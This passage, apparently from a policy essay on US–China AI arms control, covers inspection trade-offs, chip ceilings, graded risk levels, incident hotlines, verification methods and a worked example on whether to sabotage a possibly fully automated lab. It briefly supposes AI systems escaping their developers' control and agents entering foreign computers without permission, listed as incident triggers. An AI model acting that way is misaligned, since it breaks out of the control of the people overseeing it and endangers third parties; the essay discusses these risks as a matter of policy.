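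The limit on target speed had one advantage, which was that other countries could observe a target's flight. But it restricted tests rather than capability, and an interceptor that had hit only slower targets might still be able to hit a faster one. The agreement also left each side to judge whether its own interceptors that flew faster than 3 km/s were otherwise legal. Clinton did not send the agreement to the Senate, so it never took effect, and the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

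### Inspectors who learn too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states often refuse inspections that could help settle a disputed limit. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack, or to gain an edge in an arms race, than keep the deal.

In a slightly simplified form, their condition for deterring cheating is

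[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, which the other side can use to reward compliance. *G* is the gain from the new weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying to get it. The state loses its reward if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because success soon becomes obvious.

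If *λ* is 20%, *S* is 20, *G* is 80 and *k* is 2, monitoring has to catch at least 62.5% of unfinished attempts. If the weapon were worth 100, the figure would be 87.5%. Suppose satellites alone catch 40%, and any inspections thorough enough to raise this above 50% would also reveal enough to make an attack attractive. No level of inspection would then work, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

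Coe and Vaynman find this problem repeatedly in the history of arms control. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count. They did not limit aircraft, because inspections would have exposed how weak Britain's defences were. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded because satellites could by then count missile silos without inspectors. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty relied partly on a sensor at one production plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

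Checking the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests involved a similar choice. The most accurate way to measure a test's yield, to within about 10%, is to analyse its radioactive remains. But this might reveal how the bomb was designed, so the two sides used a less accurate method that revealed less.

The danger was clearer in Iraq. Inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces for banned weapons, but he also lived in them, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why he obstructed inspections, and they dismiss the more familiar view that he was trying to deter Iran. Their dismissal seems too strong, given what he told his American interrogator about Iran. He could have wanted both to protect himself and to deter Iran.

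### Where AI falls on two scales

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make this problem worst. Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, so that fact alone can't explain why states have managed to limit some and not others. The article compares technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military uses from civilian ones. If they look alike, a state has to inspect more closely to detect cheating. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces. The deeper the integration, the more unrelated secrets an inspector may see. Limits are hardest to agree on when the uses look alike and the technology is deeply integrated.

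AI is probably close to that corner. As with chemical weapons, most of the work serves both civilian and military purposes, and identical copies of a model may even be used for attack and defence. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell these uses apart might see how the model was trained, who its customers were and perhaps its weights. A rival could copy the weights and have a working model, whereas a battleship inspector could learn a good deal about a ship but could not take away a working copy of it.

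Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors could tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons, and that any trained expert could check the result. They write that no measurement of an AI system is as widely agreed on, and that methods for examining the inside of a model cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

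But different parts of AI belong in different places. An advanced chip factory or a large data centre is easy to recognise, so it resembles a missile silo more than a line of code does. The Lima commitment on human control of nuclear weapons has a different problem. Few civilian activities resemble nuclear command, but almost nothing is more secret, so neither government is likely to let the other watch how a launch order is made. (Ways of checking AI limits despite these difficulties are a separate question.)

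### How long the repairs took

| What was unclear | How the two sides dealt with it | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental breaches of the 150-kiloton limit | An agreed allowance of one or two a year | About 2, by 1976 |
| The size of Soviet tests | Joint experiments and new rules for measurement | 16, by 1990 |
| What counted as a "heavy" missile | A definition by weight, set at the SS-19 | 7, in a treaty never ratified |
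| Whether the US could test lasers in space | Opposition in Congress and a new administration | 8, by 1993 |
| The purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar | A Soviet admission | 6, by 1989 |
| Which interceptors the ABM Treaty allowed | Limits on the speed and range of test targets | About 4, but never in force |

The dispute over the size of Soviet tests was resolved most fully, and it was the only one about a physical quantity. Once both sides had measured the same explosion, neither could easily deny the result. Measurement could not settle what "heavy" meant in 1972, because both sides already knew how large the SS-19 was. They could only bargain over the definition, and by then the Soviet Union had the missiles.

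Disputes over AI limits could be of either kind. A disagreement about how much computing power a training run used is like the dispute over Kazakhstan, and a joint measurement might settle it. A disagreement about whether people still "direct" a company's research is more like the dispute over heavy missiles.

The Cold War disputes could also last for years and still matter, because the weapons changed slowly. The SS-19 was still in service when the negotiators defined it. Anthropic's way of doing research changed greatly within six months of 2026, so a definition that took seven years to agree would probably describe systems nobody used any more. The allowance for accidental breaches is the most encouraging fix for AI because it was the quickest. Before either side had ratified the treaty, both accepted that they would sometimes exceed the limit by mistake and agreed to talk when it happened.

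## What could make AI thresholds less dangerous?

In early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in the number of inspections each country would allow on its own territory every year, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. They never agreed on a number, and that August they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside. Both continued testing underground.

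Governments could set limits on AI activity they can observe rather than on the capabilities they fear. They could also replace a single threshold with a scale, agree to talk when something looks wrong, build better measurement tools, or prepare so well for a rival's progress that they need no threshold. These options address different kinds of ambiguity, and a government could adopt several at once.

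### A ceiling on chips

David Abecassis of MIRI recommends drawing red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at their concentration in data centres. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts, so it needs power lines and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. Chip factories are even rarer, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A limit on chips would therefore make it clearer where the line is and whether a rival has crossed it.

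It might also be easier to enforce. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Saboteurs would have similar trouble with AI chips of several makes spread across many buildings, but much less trouble with a half-built factory.

Abecassis wants to prevent advanced AI altogether for now, instead of deterring only the last step towards it, which is a major drawback of his proposal. He accepts that this would delay some of the technology's benefits. A low limit on chips would hold back drug discovery and translation before anyone had done anything dangerous.

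A ceiling also weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given standard in language had halved about every eight months since 2012, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14. If the halving time is *h* months, then after *t* months a training run of fixed size is worth

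2^(*t*/*h*)

times as much as it was at the start. If two states set a ceiling and never changed it, the largest permitted run would gain value as follows.

| Halving time | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3 times | 20 times |
| 8 months | 8 times | 181 times |
| 5 months | 28 times | 4,096 times |

With the middle estimate, the two states would have to cut the ceiling to an eighth of its original level within two years to keep its effect the same. After five years of such cuts, the ceiling might cover computers that universities own. Abecassis's first condition for successful deterrence is that a state can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the line. A fixed ceiling may meet this condition when the states sign the agreement, but would meet it less well every month.

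The erosion might be slower under a ceiling than it has been so far, because researchers need chips to test new methods. But automated research could speed it up, and METR found that Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 had not come from faster growth in training compute. A ceiling on training would also not restrict existing models, which could still run as thousands of research agents on rented machines.

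China may find a ceiling hard to distinguish from American export controls. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Unlike those controls, a joint ceiling would bind American companies too, but one set at today's totals would also preserve the American lead.

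### Liu Chong's levels of risk

On 28 September 2026 Liu Chong published a proposal for the new AI dialogue. Liu directs the centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. According to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese report, he argued that AI changes too quickly for anyone to fix a boundary between safe and unsafe, so the two countries should instead track how the risk changes and match their response to its level.

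To do this they would need shared definitions. Liu gave three examples: how much autonomy makes a model dangerous, when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. He did not ask either country to change its industrial policy or hand over core technology. The Korean account by 최, *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, adds that he put mutual understanding ahead of a comprehensive set of rules.

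Neither account gives the levels themselves. For automated research, they might look like this invented scale.

| Level | State of the research | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI does parts of the work under close direction | The governments exchange figures twice a year |
| 2 | AI leads at least a quarter of the work | The developer's government answers questions within a week |
| 3 | AI leads most of the work | Experts from both sides test the safeguards |
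| 4 | Nobody approves the experiments | The developer stops, or faces penalties agreed in advance |

Anthropic's own figures for August would have put it just inside level 2. Beijing might have disputed the 26%, but the dispute would have affected only whether someone in Washington had to answer letters. The main advantage of a scale is that it makes the response clearer and a mistake about where a project stands less serious. It also helps against salami tactics, since a state can answer a small step with a small response. If both governments negotiated the levels, they would also have accepted them.

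However, a scale has more boundaries to argue about than a single line, and somebody still has to decide which level a project has reached. The developer holds most of the evidence. Liu wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because most of their best models are closed to outsiders. Because his institute is close to a security ministry, many people in Washington will hear this as a request for secrets. He would exempt core technology, but that may not help much, because a company's best evidence about how far it has automated its research can also show others how to do it.

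The United States and China may be ready to discuss definitions, judging by some recent signs. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would lead them to slow frontier AI. This capability threshold would trigger a joint slowdown instead of an attack. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion. The same account says the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", so the top of the scale may soon matter for Chinese companies as well as American ones.

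### When to pick up the telephone

Lonergan thinks people should judge the new US–China incident channel as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. Such measures are voluntary and non-binding, and rivals use them to be less opaque to each other and to avoid escalating by accident. The channel is meant to help a government find out quickly whether an alarming event was deliberate. It won't slow either country's AI development or change which is ahead, and it requires no verification.

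A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model for the missing list of triggers. Each country promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, and planned missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. An officer could apply most of this list without judging anyone's motives.

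*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) compares AI with disease, for which governments already have reporting rules. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The criteria are loosely worded, but a government doesn't need to be certain about any one of them before it reports.

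Experts have suggested triggers for AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says that anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Chinese commentary collected by AI Safety in China mentions critical infrastructure, loss of control and early warning. A list that both governments could use might include these events:

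- an AI agent has entered computers in the other country without permission, whether or not it did any damage;
- a developer has lost control of a copy of a powerful model;
- an AI failure has interrupted a hospital, a bank or a power supply and could spread across borders;
- an AI system has contributed to a false alarm about an attack;
- a developer has moved up a level on the agreed scale.

Governments would most like to leave out the last item, but it would close the channel's largest gap by covering a growing capability that has not yet caused an incident.

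A channel costs little, though reports could expose weaknesses in a company's security. The greater problem is that the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the two governments make a habit of talking before a crisis. Cold War practice supports this. The American and Soviet navies met every year from the 1970s to review their incidents at sea, and from 1988 two centres exchanged routine notices about missiles, so the people involved were already used to communicating if a crisis came.

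Talking doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a crisis simulation he helped organise. The American team believed it was showing restraint, while the Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing to fight.

### What instruments could check

Verification would mostly reduce doubt about whether a rival has crossed a threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They describe verification as promising but still at an early stage.

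The first is fairly simple. A trusted server sends a chip a question and times the answer. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. The chip's owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. This would help catch smuggled chips, but it would not show what they were computing.

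To let inspectors check how a model was trained, Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a log of the whole run, and the inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether the fingerprints matched. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches and the inspectors repeated 60, they would have about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of missing all the false ones. They would need access to the model and its data, which few companies would want to give to a rival state's inspectors.

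A 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors is among the most thorough surveys of how to check whether states are following AI rules. They identified six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and ways of learning from staff, such as whistleblower protection. They concluded that states could eventually check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips, but that many of the necessary tools did not exist yet or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

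Even if all of these verification methods worked, they would miss some things. Chips hidden from inspectors would leave no log. An engineer could write down a better algorithm in a notebook that inspectors might never see. A perfect record of a training run would not reveal everything the finished model could do, or whether the people who approved the experiments had read them first. Verification therefore works much better for a ceiling on computing power than for a threshold set at fully autonomous research.

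### Having less to fear

If neither country stood to lose much from the other's AI progress, neither would need to set a red line against it. This is Frelinger and Mueller's aim with Rideout. They want the United States to prepare for new AI-enabled weapons and also to make its AI industry harder to disrupt, so that future leaders have more options however the technology develops.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, strengthen its cybersecurity and infrastructure, and practice disaster recovery. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently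 ready to do so. He concedes that promises alone won't be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little.

In the earlier example of a decision to attack, preparation that halved the loss raised the certainty a government needed from 25% to 50%. Suppose that government is in Beijing. If the United States also protected its laboratories well enough to halve the chance of successful sabotage, Beijing would have to be more than 100% sure, so an attack would never be worthwhile. Neither country can do all of this by itself, because Beijing has to reduce what it stands to lose and the United States has to protect its laboratories.

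China can protect its hospitals and power grid without alarming anyone, but moving American laboratories out of reach could hasten a Chinese attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, while Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the AI industry. It would probably be safer to protect hospitals and power grids first.

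Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually, and in some fields long before others. He accepts that a single profound threshold could change everything. Resilience also offers less protection against an AI that escapes its developer's control, since nobody knows what such a system would attack.

### Does restraint need a threat behind it?

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would agree to stop voluntarily unless they could detect violations and prevent them from succeeding. They say that governments won't hurry to install verification equipment without a strong reason, and that the prospect of sabotage would give them one. They therefore think states should begin with what each can do alone, spying and making threats, and let inspections and agreements develop from there.

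Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends nearly the opposite order. The two sides would first share research on the risks of AI models regularly, without bargaining, and would discuss red lines only after rebuilding a minimum of trust.

The historical record partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja. The superpowers measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988 without threatening sabotage, but each already had a nuclear arsenal to rely on if the other cheated. Some penalty for cheating does seem necessary, but it need not be sabotage. In Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control, a state that cheats loses the savings from the agreement because the other side goes back to competing. That penalty would be enough for most violations of a ceiling on chips. It would fail if a state could get so far ahead before anyone noticed that it no longer cared about losing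 the agreement, which is the case that worries Hendrycks and Khoja.

But sabotage may not prevent that outcome either. In exercises Abecassis has taken part in, players acting for the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed the projects but, in the games he had seen, never stopped them, even when players used missile strikes. He calls this a limited sample, and the organisers' assumptions must have influenced the results.

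| Proposal | Ambiguity it reduces most | What it costs | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on chips | Where the line lies, and whether a rival has crossed it | Delays useful AI as well | Better algorithms erode it |
| Graded levels | What response follows, and whether both sides accept it | Constant reporting | The developer holds the evidence about its level |
| Incident channel | Whether a rival has crossed the line, if the rival answers | Little money, some exposure of weaknesses | The rival may not answer |
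| Verification | Whether a rival has crossed the line | New equipment and less secrecy | It can't show who really directs the research |
| Rideout and mutual restraint | Whether anyone will attack, if rivals believe the promise | Years of spending on defence and recovery | One decisive breakthrough would defeat it |

### One suspicious report under three policies

Suppose American intelligence learns that a Chinese laboratory has 8,000 AI agents running experiments every night, and that for three weeks no person has rejected anything they proposed. The reviewers may have stopped reading the proposals, or the proposals may have become good. Washington estimates a 31% chance that the research is fully automated. As in the earlier example, sabotage is sure to work and a second, equally reliable report is due in a month, so attacking now is worth 6 units and waiting is worth 15.

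Governments sometimes come close to acting on reports like this. According to an analysis in *The National Interest*, as summarised by Al Bayan, an AI-assisted intelligence report in September wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned of the error.

*A precise line.* Washington has publicly pledged to sabotage any project that runs more than 5,000 agents without human approval. The advantage of a precise line is that the laboratory knew the number and had a chance to stay below it. But the report shows only how many agents there are, not whether people really approve their work. If the report leaks and the president would lose 20 units of credibility by delaying a month, waiting is worth −5 and attacking is still worth 6, so Washington attacks.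 There is a 69% chance that people were still in charge at the laboratory it hit.

*A vague line.* Washington has said only that it will not tolerate reckless automation, so it can wait for the second report without embarrassment, and waiting is the better choice. But the laboratory could not have known that 8,000 agents would cause alarm. American agencies might also try an inexpensive covert intrusion in the meantime, since at their current level of suspicion even an attempt that would probably fail can be worth making. If the laboratory discovered the intrusion, it would probably move its work somewhere safer, and the two governments would still not have discussed the agents.

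Under a graded scheme with a channel to Beijing, the report puts the laboratory at level 3 or level 4, and Washington doesn't have to decide which before it responds. It asks Beijing for a random sample of the approval records, with the reviewers' comments, within a week. Suppose a laboratory with people in charge could produce convincing records 80% of the time, and one without them could fake such records 20% of the time. A convincing answer would then lower Washington's estimate of the chance of a real crossing from 31% to 10%, and an unconvincing one would raise it to 64%. If Washington attacked only after an unconvincing answer, the chance that it would hit an innocent laboratory would fall from 69% to 14%, and the chance that it would miss a real crossing would be about 6%.

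A second intelligence report would be just as informative as an answer, so the main advantage of asking is speed. If there were a 25% chance that the laboratory would become invulnerable within the month, waiting for the report would be worth about 11 units, while waiting a week for the answer would be worth about 14. However, Beijing would learn from the question exactly what had worried the Americans, and could tell the laboratory to keep better records.

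The result depends on how easily a laboratory could deceive the Americans. If a laboratory without human reviewers could fake convincing records half the time, a convincing answer would lower the estimated chance that it had no reviewers only to 22%. Beijing might also refuse to reply because it regarded the question as spying. The two governments would have to agree in advance on the consequence of silence, which both could at least observe. For example, sales of certain chips could stop until Beijing answered.
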